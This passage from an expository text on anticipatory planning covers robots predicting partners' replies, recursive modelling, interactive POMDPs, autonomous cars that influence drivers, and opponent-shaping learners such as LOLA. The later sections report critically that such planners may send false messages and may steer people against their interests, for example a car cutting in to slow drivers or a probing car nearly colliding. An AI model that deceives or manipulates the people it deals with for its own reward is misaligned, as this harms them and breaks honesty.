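| Open the door | Go on without the parcel | 6 | 5 |
| Open the door | Take the lift | 3 | 3 |
| Drive on | Take the lift | 3 | 6 |
| Drive on | Struggle with the door | 1 | 8 |

Without anticipation, the helper compares 8 with 5 and drives on. With anticipation, it first finds the partner's best reply to each plan. If the helper opens the door, the partner does best to carry the parcel. If the helper drives on, the partner does best to take the lift. The two plans are therefore worth

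$$5+0.9\times4=8.6\quad\text{and}\quad 8-2=6$$

The helper opens the door, even though it gives no weight at all to the partner's welfare.

Now suppose the helper is wrong about the credit for parcels, and the partner goes on without this parcel. Helping then yields 5, while driving on would have yielded 6, so helping was a mistake. A helper that had not considered the partner would have made the better choice, but for a poor reason, since it would have expected 8.

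A small error about the partner can cause a larger error in the helper's estimate of its own result. Carrying the parcel and going on without it differ in value by only 1 for the partner, but by 3.6 for the helper. If the helper overestimates the value of the credit by slightly more than 1, it predicts the wrong reply and overestimates its own result by 3.6.

A helper with a social preference, which gives weight $w$ to the partner's utility, has less reason to regret the mistake. Opening the door is worth $5+6w$ if the partner then leaves without the parcel, and driving on is worth $6+3w$, so opening the door is still better if $w$ is more than one third.

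Boella and Damiano's agent would at least notice that something had gone wrong. After each action, it recalculates the expected utility of the rest of its plan and looks for a better plan if the figure has changed significantly. When the partner leaves without the parcel, the figure drops from 8.6 to 5. The agent can then replan the delivery, but it cannot recover the 3 it spent on the door.

### What the partner can tell apart

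In the example, the partner has to decide whether to take the parcel before it knows whether the laboratory is locked. Game theorists describe this with an *information set*, a group of states that an agent cannot tell apart when it chooses. The agent must make the same choice in all of them. "Laboratory open" and "laboratory locked" belong to one information set, so the partner takes the parcel in both cases. If the planner simulated the two states separately, it would wrongly predict that the partner leaves the parcel behind when the laboratory is locked, because 6 is more than 2.5.

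The version of the formula with probabilities therefore has one reply for each information set $I$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho^{*}(I)&=\arg\max_{\rho}\;\sum_{s\in I}B_y(s\mid I)\sum_{s'}B_y(s'\mid s,\rho)\,U_y(s')\\
\pi^{*}&=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{I}\sum_{s\in I}P_x(s\mid\pi)\sum_{s'}P_x\big(s'\mid s,\rho^{*}(I)\big)\,U_x(s')
\end{aligned}
$$

The state after the helper's plan is $s$, and the state after the partner's reply is $s'$. $P_x$ stands for the helper's own probabilities, and $B_y$ for the probabilities it thinks the partner has. In the parcel example, both robots give the laboratory a 90% chance of being open. The results can be quite different when the robots disagree about this chance.

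Suppose the helper has just passed the laboratory and knows it is locked, while the partner still thinks it is probably open. The partner will take the parcel and bring it back. Opening the door is then worth 5 to the helper and driving on is worth 6, so it should drive on.

Or suppose the helper knows that the laboratory is open, but the partner thinks there is only a 50% chance of this. Carrying the parcel is now worth $0.5\times7.5+0.5\times2.5=5$ to the partner, which is less than the 6 for going on without it. The partner will leave the parcel, and the helper again gets only 5 by opening the door.

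This time the helper can add a message to its plan. If it tells the partner that the laboratory is open and the partner believes it, the partner takes the parcel and the helper gets $5+4=9$, minus the cost of the message. Without the message it can get at most 6, so the message is worth sending if it costs less than 3. The planner needs no special rule about when to inform a partner, because it predicts the reaction to a plan with a message as it would for any other plan. However, the formulas do not require the message to be true.

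The partner may also fail to notice the help, for example if it is waiting round the corner and cannot see the helper open the door. "Door open" and "door shut" are then in the same information set, and if the partner thinks the door is probably shut, it takes the lift either way. Opening the door is then worth $5-2=3$ to the helper, the worst result in the table. A helper that expects something in return must therefore make sure that the partner can see what it has done.

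### Why both agents maximise

A chess program that uses the *minimax* method assumes its opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program, and chooses the move with the best result under that assumption. The assumption is sensible in chess because one player's gain is the other's loss. Readers who know this method may expect the helper to prepare for the worst reply too.

At the heavy door, a minimax planner would expect the partner to take the lift after either plan, since that is always the worst reply for the helper. It would compare 3 with 6 and drive on. But a partner that had just got its door opened would have to give up something worth 7 to it for something worth 3, merely to make the helper wait. When the partner takes the lift after a refusal, it does so because that is its best remaining route, and the helper's delay is a side effect.

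In the Turin planner, the helper therefore maximises its own utility and assumes that the partner will maximise the partner's, whether this helps or hurts the helper. If the two agents have the same beliefs and the partner's utility is the negative of the helper's, the formula gives the same answer as minimax. If the two utilities are equal, the agents are full collaborators, as in an assistance game. Most encounters between two robots with separate jobs fall between these two cases.

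The helper would also be wrong to assume that the partner will choose whatever suits the helper best. Under this assumption, opening the door is worth 8.6 and driving on is worth 8, so the helper opens the door, which happens to be the right plan. But it would also open the door if the partner had no interest in the parcel, and would then end up with 5.

Minimax offers a guarantee that anticipatory planning lacks. If the table lists every possible reply, driving on never leaves the helper with less than 6, while opening the door might leave it with 3. The guarantee may be worth having if the helper knows nothing about what the partner wants. But a helper that knows the partner's preferences even roughly will usually do worse by treating the partner as an enemy.

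### When the planner may discard a plan

Pruning saves an ordinary planner a lot of work, but it can make an anticipatory planner discard a good plan before simulating the partner's reaction. Without that reaction, driving on is worth between 7 and 8, depending on the corridor. Opening the door first lowers the value by 3, to between 4 and 5. The usual rule would discard this second plan because its highest possible value, 5, is below the first plan's lowest, 7. The helper would then never simulate the partner's reaction, which raises the value of opening the door to 8.6.

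The rule is sound as long as each interval covers every outcome the plan could lead to. An interval calculated before the reaction does not cover the parcel being carried for free or the lift being taken away, so the planner must add the reactions before pruning.

Having to predict the partner's reaction weakens the main advantage of starting with abstract plans. The partner's reaction to "get the parcel to the laboratory somehow" depends on whether the detailed plan includes opening the door. The planner has to fill in at least the details the partner would notice or care about before it can predict the reaction. It can choose the corridor later if the partner's reaction does not depend on it.

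The planner can still prune early if it knows how much difference a reaction could make. Suppose that no reaction can raise the helper's utility by more than $g$ or lower it by more than $d$. Let $u_A$ be the upper end of plan $A$'s interval before the reaction, and let $l_B$ be the lower end of plan $B$'s. It is safe to discard $A$ if

$$u_A+g<l_B-d,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad l_B-u_A>g+d$$

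At the door, a reaction can add at most 4 to a plan's value and take away at most 2, so the planner can safely drop a plan only if the gap between it and a better plan is more than 6. The gap between driving on and opening the door is $7-5=2$, so the planner keeps both. It also has to keep the mail service, with a gap of 3, which the ordinary planner could drop at once. It can drop a plan worth nothing, which would be 7 below driving on. The bounds make pruning safe, but when reactions matter a lot, they leave the planner with many more plans to examine.

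The usual rule does work when the planner simulates the partner, because this method stops at the partner's reply and doesn't model any reaction to it. The planner must compare the possible replies by the partner's utility. If it used the helper's utility, it would discard replies that the partner may well choose.

Stopping the simulation early can also be a problem, because the helper may be unable to decide whether to help. Boella uses an *anytime algorithm*, which has an answer ready whenever it is interrupted and improves it if given longer. Suppose the planner has worked out that, after the helper opens the door, going through is worth between 6 and 7 to the partner, but has not yet separated going through with the parcel from going through without it. It can already rule out the lift, which is worth 3. But the helper's result could be anywhere between 5 and 8.6, so the planner cannot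 tell whether opening the door is better than driving on, which is worth 6. Stopping early matters less when the helper is planning only its own actions, since it can settle for a slightly worse corridor.

### A partner that does not choose its best reply

The nested formula assumes that the partner always chooses the reply with the highest utility. Real partners make mistakes or overlook options. The helper can allow for this by using the formula for roughly rational behaviour from inverse planning, which makes better replies more likely but not certain.

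With $\beta=1$ and the partner's values in the table, a partner that finds the door open has a 72% chance of carrying the parcel, a 27% chance of going on without it and a 1% chance of taking the lift. Opening the door is then worth about 7.6 to the helper. If the helper drives on instead, the partner has an 88% chance of taking the lift, so driving on is worth about 6.2. Helping is still better, but by less than before. It pays off because the partner tends to choose the actions it values more. If the partner chose at random, opening the door would be worth about 5.5 and driving on would be worth 7.

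Even a perfectly rational partner is hard to predict when its options tie. If carrying the parcel and going on without it were worth exactly the same to the partner, the formula would not determine which to expect. A cautious helper would assume the lower value, 5, and drive on, while one that treated the two replies as equally likely would expect 6.8 and open the door.

### Uncertainty about what the partner wants

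The helper also needs to know the partner's preferences. If it has only probabilities for them, it should predict a reply for each possibility and then average its own results:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,U_x\big(R_x(\pi,\rho^{*}_{\theta}(\pi))\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for one possible set of preferences, and $\rho^{*}_{\theta}$ is the best reply of a partner with those preferences. Inverse planning can supply the probabilities $P(\theta)$.

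Averaging the partner's possible utilities and simulating one average partner saves time but can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all delivery robots get credit for parcels and value carrying this one at 7, while the other half get no credit and value it at 4. Both kinds value going on without it at 6. The average value of carrying the parcel is 5.5, so the average partner would leave it behind. The helper would therefore expect 5 from opening the door and would drive on, which is worth 6 to it. But half of the partners would take the parcel, so opening the door is worth $0.5\times8.6+0.5\times5=6.8$ to the helper, which is more than driving on.

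The partner has to choose while it is still unsure about the laboratory, so the helper should predict a choice that takes the partner's probabilities into account. The partner knows its own preferences but the helper is unsure of them, so the helper should predict a choice for each set of preferences the partner might have, then weight each prediction by how likely that set is.

If $q$ is the probability that the partner will carry the parcel, opening the door is worth $5+3.6q$. When the partner is certain to take the lift after a refusal, opening the door is better than driving on if $q$ is more than about 28%. Helping can therefore be the better choice even when the partner probably won't carry the parcel.

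### Stopping after one reply

The calculation ends with the partner's reply. It leaves out what the helper might do next, such as lending the partner its key if the laboratory turns out to be locked, and any attempt by the partner to predict the helper. Longer chains of prediction can include both, but they need more computation.

Because the partner replies last, the planner does not automatically assume it will keep a promise. Suppose a partner with no interest in parcels promises to carry this one if the helper opens the door. Once the door is open, the partner can get 4 by keeping its promise or 6 by breaking it. The helper should expect it to break the promise unless breaking it would also lead to a loss of more than 2, for example because other robots would stop helping it. John's promise to translate Carol's Greek once she has reset the server has the same weakness, because he will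 already have what he wanted when he has to keep it.

Threats work the same way. If the partner threatens to block the corridor after a refusal, the helper should take the threat seriously only if blocking the corridor would then be the partner's best choice.

### How much simulation the helper can afford

Suppose the helper has 20 plans and each leads to 3 situations that the partner could tell apart. The helper then has to solve up to 60 planning problems for the partner, as well as its own. At a tenth of a second each, these take up to 6 seconds, and by then the partner may already have headed for the lift. If the partner could have any of 5 sets of preferences, the maximum rises to 300 problems and half a minute.

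The planner can save work by reusing a predicted reaction when several plans leave the partner in the same situation. Taking the main or the back corridor makes no difference to a partner at the heavy door, so one simulation is enough for both plans.

Another option is to predict what the partner's program will do without solving a planning problem for it. In *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, Hübner, Burattini and colleagues (2025) use simulation to let an agent foresee its own behaviour and improve its present decisions. The simulation models the agent as well as the environment, which is more usual. A helper could simulate its partner in a similar way if it had a copy of the partner's program. Many BDI agents choose from a library of ready-made plans, so the helper would only need to find which stored plan an open door triggers. This would also work when the stored plan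 is not the partner's best option. Two robots from the same manufacturer might have copies of each other's programs, but a robot that meets a stranger at the door would still have to predict its behaviour from its goals and some assumption about how rationally it pursues them.

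## Longer chains of prediction, and influence on the other agent

Looking one reply ahead is enough when the partner sees the helper's action before responding. But suppose the delivery robot is in a side corridor, out of sight of the heavy door, and must decide now whether to push its trolley to the door or the lift. Its best choice depends on whether the repair robot will hold the door, and whether that is worthwhile depends on where the delivery robot goes.

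### When the partner also predicts the helper

In *recursive modelling*, an agent predicts another agent that is itself making predictions. The Recursive Modeling Method, described in Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling* (1995), arranges these predictions as a tree of payoff tables. The top table gives the helper's payoff for every combination of actions. The next level gives the partner's payoffs, with one table for each kind of partner the helper might be facing and a probability for each. The level below that represents the helper as each of those partners sees it, and so on.

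Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that the tree has to end because an agent always runs out of knowledge about what others know. At that point, the method treats every action as equally likely. A branch can also end with something that does not reason. If the object in the corridor might be furniture, the prediction on that branch is that it will stay where it is. The helper solves the tree from the bottom up, using the answer at each level as the prediction for the level above.

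For the two robots, the values from the parcel example give a two-by-two table. The first number in each cell is the helper's payoff and the second is the partner's:

| | Partner goes to the door | Partner goes to the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Helper holds the door | 8.6, 7 | 3, 3 |
| Helper drives on | 8, 1 | 6, 3 |

At depth one, the helper assumes that the partner has no idea what the helper will do. Going to the door is then worth $0.5\times7+0.5\times1=4$ to the partner and taking the lift is worth 3, so the partner goes to the door. The helper holds it open, because 8.6 is more than 8.

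At depth two, the helper assumes that the partner is making a depth-one prediction. This partner expects the helper to have no idea where the partner will go. Such a helper would value holding the door at 5.8 and driving on at 7, so it would drive on. The partner therefore takes the lift, and the helper does better to drive on, which gives it 6 instead of 3.

At depth three the helper holds the door again, and at depth four it drives on. Vidal and Durfee (1994) report in *RMM's Solution Concept and the Equilibrium Point Solution* that early versions of the method also alternated, giving one answer for an odd number of levels and another for an even number. The usual solution in game theory is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither agent would gain by changing its own choice alone. This does not settle what the helper should do either, because the table has two such equilibria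 in which neither agent chooses at random. In one, the robots meet at the door, and in the other, the helper drives on while the partner takes the lift.

Researchers tried to stop the answers from alternating by giving less weight to the deepest levels. Vidal and Durfee proved that this version heads towards an equilibrium but usually fails to settle there. They preferred to give the helper explicit probabilities for how deeply its partner reasons. If the partner will come to the door with probability $q$, the helper should hold it when

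$$8.6q+3(1-q)>8q+6(1-q),\quad\text{or}\quad q>\frac{5}{6}$$

Holding the door gains 0.6 if the depth-one prediction is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, so the helper should act on the prediction only if it is more than 83% sure. A short message would be safer. If the helper announces that it will hold the door and the partner believes this, the partner comes, and the helper then has no reason not to hold it.

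Getting the partner's payoff table right can matter as much as the depth of the prediction. In an example from Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, two robots scout a dangerous site. Both benefit from whatever either observes, but travel reduces only the utility of the robot that makes the trip. The first robot can observe from a near point, where the information is worth 2 and travel subtracts 1, or from a higher point, where the information is worth 4 and travel subtracts 2. Trees probably hide the higher point from the second robot, which has a 10% chance of knowing about it. If it knows, it will go there, and otherwise it will stay put. The first robot's expected utility is 1.4 for the near point, 2 for the higher point and 0.4 for staying still, so it goes to the higher point. If the chance that the second robot knows about the higher point were above 25%, the first robot should choose the near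 point instead.

### Keeping track of what the partner believes

The two robots in the corridor choose only once. When agents act repeatedly, each learns as it acts, and the helper has to keep track of what its partner has learned. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011), which first appeared in 2005, models this by extending the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent cannot see the state of the world directly and keeps a probability for every possible state. An ordinary POMDP treats other agents as noise in the environment.

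In an *interactive* POMDP, a state has two parts: a physical state $s$ and a model $m$ of the partner, which can include the partner's own beliefs and preferences. After the helper takes an action $a_x$ and makes an observation $o_x$, it updates its belief $b$ as follows, in simplified notation:

$$b'(s',m')\propto\sum_{s,m}b(s,m)\sum_{a_y}P(a_y\mid m)\,T(s'\mid s,a)\,O_x(o_x\mid s',a)\sum_{o_y}O_y(o_y\mid s',a)\,P(m'\mid m,a_y,o_y)$$

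Here $a$ is the pair of actions $(a_x,a_y)$. The helper uses the partner's old model to predict what the partner did, and $T$ to work out how the world then changed. $O_x$ measures how well the result fits the helper's own observation. The last sum covers everything the partner might have observed and how each observation would have changed the partner's beliefs.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. An agent gains 10 for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also give up 1 to listen, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. In the two-agent version, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. Each agent may hear the creak of a door the other has opened, but sometimes mishears.

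Suppose the helper listens twice and hears a growl from the left both times. If it were alone, it would be 97% sure that the tiger is on the left and could open the right door. But if the partner opened a door between the two growls, the first growl no longer counts as evidence, and the helper can be only 85% sure. Opening the right door then has an expected value of $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$.

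How the helper should interpret a creak depends on its model of the partner. If it expects the partner to open each door 10% of the time, hearing a creak from the left with the second growl lowers the probability to just under 90%, which is slightly too low for opening the door to be better than listening again. An ordinary POMDP could include the 10% as noise, but it could not revise the figure during the game. In an interactive POMDP, the helper can use the growls that the partner has probably heard to work out how likely the partner is to open a door.

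The partner's beliefs can include beliefs about the helper, so the nesting could go on forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore also define a finite version. At level 0, an agent treats the other as noise. At level 1, it models a level-0 agent, and so on. If each level has at most $M$ models, a problem with $l$ levels requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With 10 models and 3 levels, that is about 1,000 POMDPs, and even one can be very hard to solve.

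In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduce the computation needed to track nested beliefs by replacing the full set with a limited number of samples at each level. However, the number of possible policies, or complete plans for what to do after every series of observations, is still a problem.

Even with more computing power, an agent that reasons through a fixed number of levels may fail to predict a partner that reasons more deeply. Without such a limit, the agent would have to model a partner that is modelling it in full, which leads to the same kind of self-reference that makes some problems in logic unsolvable.

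### Planning around a driver's response

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent can change another's beliefs only by changing the world in ways the other can observe. This rules out what they call "mind control", but the helper can still choose an action because of how the partner will react to it.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that does this on the road. Self-driving cars traditionally predicted where other cars would go and then kept out of their way, which made them timid and hard to read. Sadigh and colleagues instead had the car predict how a human driver would respond to each of its possible manoeuvres. (The car is the helper here, though it mostly helps itself.) With $u_x$ for the car's planned steering and acceleration and $u_y$ for the driver's, the car solves one optimisation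 inside another:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_y^{*}(u_x)&=\arg\max_{u_y}\;R_y(u_x,u_y)\\
u_x^{*}&=\arg\max_{u_x}\;R_x\big(u_x,u_y^{*}(u_x)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

This has the same structure as the Turin planner's calculation, but a car cannot go through a short list of plans, because it can vary its steering and speed continuously. It has to improve its plan in small steps, and for this it needs to know how a slight change in its own plan would alter the driver's best response. At that best response, a small change by the driver makes no difference to the driver's reward, so the first derivative of $R_y$ is zero. Differentiating this condition gives

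$$\frac{\partial u_y^{*}}{\partial u_x}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2R_y}{\partial u_y^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2R_y}{\partial u_y\,\partial u_x}$$

The first factor makes the driver's response smaller if the driver would lose a lot by moving away from the best action. The second measures how much the car's plan changes what the driver gains by acting differently. The car plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

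The car learns the driver's reward function beforehand from recorded driving, using a form of inverse planning. It also assumes that the driver can foresee the car's next few moves and will not try to influence the car in return. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, defends this simplification by arguing that people do not solve games in everyday tasks.

In the user study, ten people drove in a simple two-dimensional simulator alongside an autonomous car. The car was rewarded for driving fast without crashing, and in some conditions also for causing a particular human reaction. None of its manoeuvres for producing these reactions was programmed in advance. When the extra reward was for slowing the driver down, the car merged in front of people, and they drove significantly more slowly. To make drivers move sideways, it blocked two lanes. To get drivers to go first at a crossroads,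 it backed up slightly, and significantly more of them did.

Drivers changed their speed less than the simulated driver in the car's model did. The study was also small, with only one human driver on the road at a time, so it is best read as an early demonstration that this kind of planning can influence people at all. In a longer version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) also found that the car drove more efficiently than one that treated people as moving obstacles.

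### Partners that learn

A driver who brakes the first time a car cuts in may speed up the tenth time to keep it out. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that existing methods influenced people in the first few encounters, but people later learned to avoid or ignore the robot. They attribute this to the partner model, which assumes a person always responds to the same behaviour in the same way.

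In Sagheb and colleagues' framework, the robot's action affects both the person's present response and their later strategy. The robot cannot see this strategy, so it assigns probabilities to several ways the person might be adapting and updates them as it goes. They tested the framework with 11 people near a drone and 20 in a driving simulator. Over more than 25 repeated interactions, it maintained the robot's influence better than earlier methods.

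When the partner is a learning program, the helper may be able to calculate how the partner will change. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use this in a method known as LOLA. Let $\theta_x$ and $\theta_y$ be the adjustable settings of the two agents' policies, and let $V_x$ and $V_y$ be the total rewards they can expect. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta_x$ to increase $V_x(\theta_x,\theta_y)$, as if the partner were going to stay the same. A LOLA agent looks at its reward after the partner's next learning step:

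$$V_x(\theta_x,\;\theta_y+\Delta\theta_y),\qquad\Delta\theta_y=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_y}V_y(\theta_x,\theta_y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the partner's step, and the gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a reward increases fastest. Because the partner's step depends on $\theta_x$, the helper can change its own policy to alter what the partner learns. For small steps, this leads to the update

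$$\Delta\theta_x=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_x}V_x+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_y}V_x\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_x}\nabla_{\theta_y}V_y$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the helper's step. The first term is ordinary learning. The second combines how much a change in the partner would benefit the helper with how much the helper can affect that change. Shaping another agent's learning in this way is called *opponent shaping*, even when the two agents are not really opponents.

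Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round, both players got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got −3 and the other got 0. A learner does better by defecting against an agent that always cooperates, since it gets 0 instead of −1. Against an agent that copies the learner's last move, steady cooperation earns the learner about −1 a round and steady defection about −2. An agent that anticipates the other's learning therefore has a reason to copy the other's last move.

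In 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners ended up defecting and averaged a reward of −1.98 a round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and their behaviour matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the ordinary learners. None of the agents had a social preference. Each agent's policy in this experiment was just five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible result of the previous round.

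The agents could also read each other's settings exactly, which a robot meeting a stranger could not do. Foerster and colleagues dropped this assumption in a harder game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins. Any coin is worth 1 point to the agent that takes it, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's settings, and about 60% of the time when they had to infer the settings from behaviour.

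### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. This can push the agents away from a stable outcome they have already reached. The COLA method is designed to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. According to *LOQA* (2024), another variant called stable opponent shaping combines LOLA with a simpler form of look-ahead that converges more reliably.

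Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to shape a partner. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is for an agent than what that agent would get on average in the same situation. The method replaces the helper's own advantage $A_x$ with a modified one. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two agents is:

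$$A_x^{*}(t)=A_x(t)+\lambda\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_x(k)\right)A_y(t)$$

Here $\gamma$ makes older events count less and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the shaping. The expression in brackets measures how well things have gone for the helper so far. If they have gone well, the helper becomes more likely to choose actions that are good for the partner.

Suppose that holding the heavy door has an advantage of −3 for the helper and 5 for the partner, and that $\lambda\gamma$ is 0.2. Training makes holding the door more likely once the sum in brackets exceeds 3, because $0.2\times3\times5$ offsets the loss of 3. The factor in front of $A_y$ acts like the weight $w$ in a social preference, and must likewise exceed 0.6. But here the weight depends on experience, much as a helper's willingness does under Sen's rule. Unlike Sen's balance, the sum does not separate what the helper gained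 through the partner from what it gained through its own good choices.

Duque and colleagues prove that earlier opponent-shaping methods do the same thing implicitly. In several social dilemmas, where each agent has an incentive to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off, their agents cooperated more than those trained with earlier methods and resisted exploitation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* notes that their method can handle more than two agents and actions that vary continuously, such as amounts of money. That makes it more practical than LOLA, but the agents still train together many times, so it would not let two robots that meet once at a door shape each other.

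### Steering a partner against its interests

An agent rewarded for the reactions it causes has a reason to cause them even when they are bad for its partner. In the driving study, the car that cut in front of human drivers earned more reward the slower they drove. Braking was the drivers' best response once the car was in their way, but they would have been better off if it had stayed in its lane. The fact that a partner is making its best response therefore does not show that the agent helped it.

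The helper makes the same nested calculation whether it opens a door so that the partner will carry a parcel or blocks a corridor so that the partner will stay out of the lift. The helper would also send a false message if the resulting reaction was useful enough. Sagheb and colleagues warn that people could drive more aggressively if cars keep merging in front of them. They also cite research in which recommendation systems changed people's preferences over time, often to their detriment.

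An agent can't simply avoid influencing others, since any visible action can affect what they do. Even a car that always yields may teach people to drive aggressively around it. Influence can also benefit both sides. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner got −1.54 a round, compared with −1.99 against another ordinary learner. The LOLA agent did better, with −1.28. It had shaped its partner for its own benefit, and the partner gained because cooperation happened to suit both of them.

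One remedy is to give the helper a social preference, so that the car weighs the driver's delay against the time it saves by merging. An assistance game goes further by making the partner's reward the helper's only objective. Both remedies depend on the helper correctly estimating what the partner wants. They are harder to apply if the helper can change the partner's preferences, because an outcome may then be good by the new preferences but bad by the old ones.

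Sagheb and colleagues propose modelling long-term adaptation, which would discourage a car from provoking drivers who will later get in its way. But they define influence as a change in people's behaviour that increases the robot's reward, so their studies show that a robot can keep its influence for longer, not that people are better off. Under this definition, delaying a driver every day would not count as a problem if the driver put up with it.

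Advantage Alignment gives the helper a reason to benefit a partner when their dealings have gone well, and the results in social dilemmas suggest this can support cooperation. After a run of losses, however, the sum in brackets is negative, so the formula favours actions that harm the partner. This may deter other programs from exploiting the helper, but it would be alarming in a household robot. None of these experiments tested whether a remedy protects people from a helper that benefits from steering them.

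### When the partner model is wrong

Another level of prediction is useful only if it could change the helper's choice and the partner reasons at the level the helper assumes. In the prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues tried a second-order agent that assumed its partner was using LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it got −1.17 a round, while an ordinary LOLA agent in its place got −1.04. The extra level took more computation and left both agents worse off, even though the assumption about the partner was correct.

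The helper can sometimes learn from past behaviour how deeply its partner reasons. In the example of the delivery robot in the side corridor, the repair robot might be 60% sure that the delivery robot is the simple kind, which goes to the door, and 40% sure that it is the kind that makes a depth-one prediction and takes the lift. Each kind makes its expected choice 90% of the time. If the repair robot has once seen the delivery robot choose the door in the same situation, it can be 93% sure that this is the simple kind. The chance that the delivery robot will come to the door is then about 84%, just high enough to make holding the door worthwhile.

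On the road, mistakes are much more serious. Suppose a car gains 2 points by merging if the other driver brakes, but loses 100 if the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake. The car should merge only if it is more than 98% sure that the driver will brake. A model learned from average drivers cannot provide that much confidence about this particular driver.

Sadigh therefore had the car test the driver before relying on a response. The car's reward included a bonus for reducing its uncertainty, so it might, for example, move slightly into the next lane and watch the driver's response. Attentive drivers tended to react, while distracted ones often did not. In a simulator study, eight people drove either attentively or while playing a game on a phone. The car was better at telling the two apart when it probed drivers than when it only watched them.

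Probing also influences the driver, and it can be dangerous if the driver is distracted. The car usually backed off when it got no reaction. But Sadigh reports that the car's reward function, meant to balance safety against progress, sometimes allowed it to get dangerously close to the other car or even collide with it. Elsewhere in the thesis, she examines whether the car would remain safe if the driver's real reward function differed from the learned one by a limited amount. Such a check can rule out a manoeuvre that is safe only if the driver behaves exactly as predicted.

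## From the chosen plan to a lasting intention

In the parcel example, the planner gives opening the heavy door a value of 8.6 and driving on a value of 6. These values hold at one moment, but opening the door takes a few minutes. To turn the better plan into an intention, the repair robot must check that the plan fits with what it already intends, keep to it when small things change, and drop it when the reason for it is gone. Suppose the robot has agreed to meet a technician by the lift at 11.40, but its planner took into account only the parcel and the door. Opening the door may then have the highest value even though the robot can't both do it and make the meeting.

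### The beliefs behind an adopted goal

Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, describe how a desire becomes an intention. They start from the principle that an agent cannot activate, choose or pursue a goal without beliefs that support it. A goal goes through four stages, each with its own beliefs. Here they are for the goal of getting the delivery robot's trolley through the door:

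| Stage | What the agent's beliefs must allow | At the heavy door |
|---|---|---|
| Active goal | Something triggers the goal | The helper believes that the partner wants the trolley through |
| Pursuable goal | The goal is not already achieved, impossible or about to come true by itself | The trolley is still outside, the door isn't locked and nobody else is about to open it |
| Chosen goal | The goal is worth its costs, and no preferred goal conflicts with it | Opening the door is worth more than driving on and leaves time for the meeting |
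| Executive goal | The agent is competent, conditions are right and it knows what to do | The helper can reach the handle and knows that pulling it opens the door |

The trolley goal is active under weak adoption and chosen under strong adoption. Several of the tests require only that the agent not believe anything that counts against the goal, so a helper that has never considered whether the door is locked can still treat the goal as pursuable.

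Paglieri and Castelfranchi distinguish three kinds of conflict between goals. Two goals may be impossible to achieve in the same world, as when another robot wants the door kept shut. They may compete for time or equipment, like the door and the meeting with the technician. Or one may make the other unnecessary, as when the helper could send its parcel with the partner or by the mail service. The agent chooses between conflicting goals based on how much it values each and how soon each will expire. It may choose the meeting simply because the technician leaves at 11.45, while the trolley can wait.

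Choosing the goal is still not quite the same as having an intention. The agent must also choose an action $a$ and believe that it is a means to the goal $p$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{FUTURE-INT}(p)&\equiv\text{C-GOAL}(p)\wedge\text{C-GOAL}(a)\wedge\text{BEL}(a\text{ is a means to }p)\\
\text{PRESENT-INT}(p)&\equiv\text{C-GOAL}(p)\wedge\text{E-GOAL}(a)\wedge\text{BEL}(a\text{ is a means to }p)
\end{aligned}
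$$

C-GOAL marks a chosen goal, and E-GOAL marks an executive goal. The helper has a future-directed intention while it is rolling towards the door, and a present-directed intention when it is ready to pull the handle. Bratman treats intentions as a basic kind of mental state, whereas Paglieri and Castelfranchi build them out of goals and beliefs.

The stages may not always come in this order. The anticipatory planner, for example, plans before it deliberates, so it needs some of the means-end beliefs in the last row of the table before it can choose the goal.

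Castelfranchi (1996) argues in *Reasons* that an agent's supporting beliefs guide how it revises its goals as well as how it forms them. The beliefs in the table can therefore also give the helper reasons to stop. If a passing technician opens the door, or the handle comes off, the helper loses a belief that its intention depends on. This explains when an intention should end better than why it should last until then, and Paglieri and Castelfranchi list the inertia of intentions among the problems they still have to solve.

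### When the reason for helping disappears

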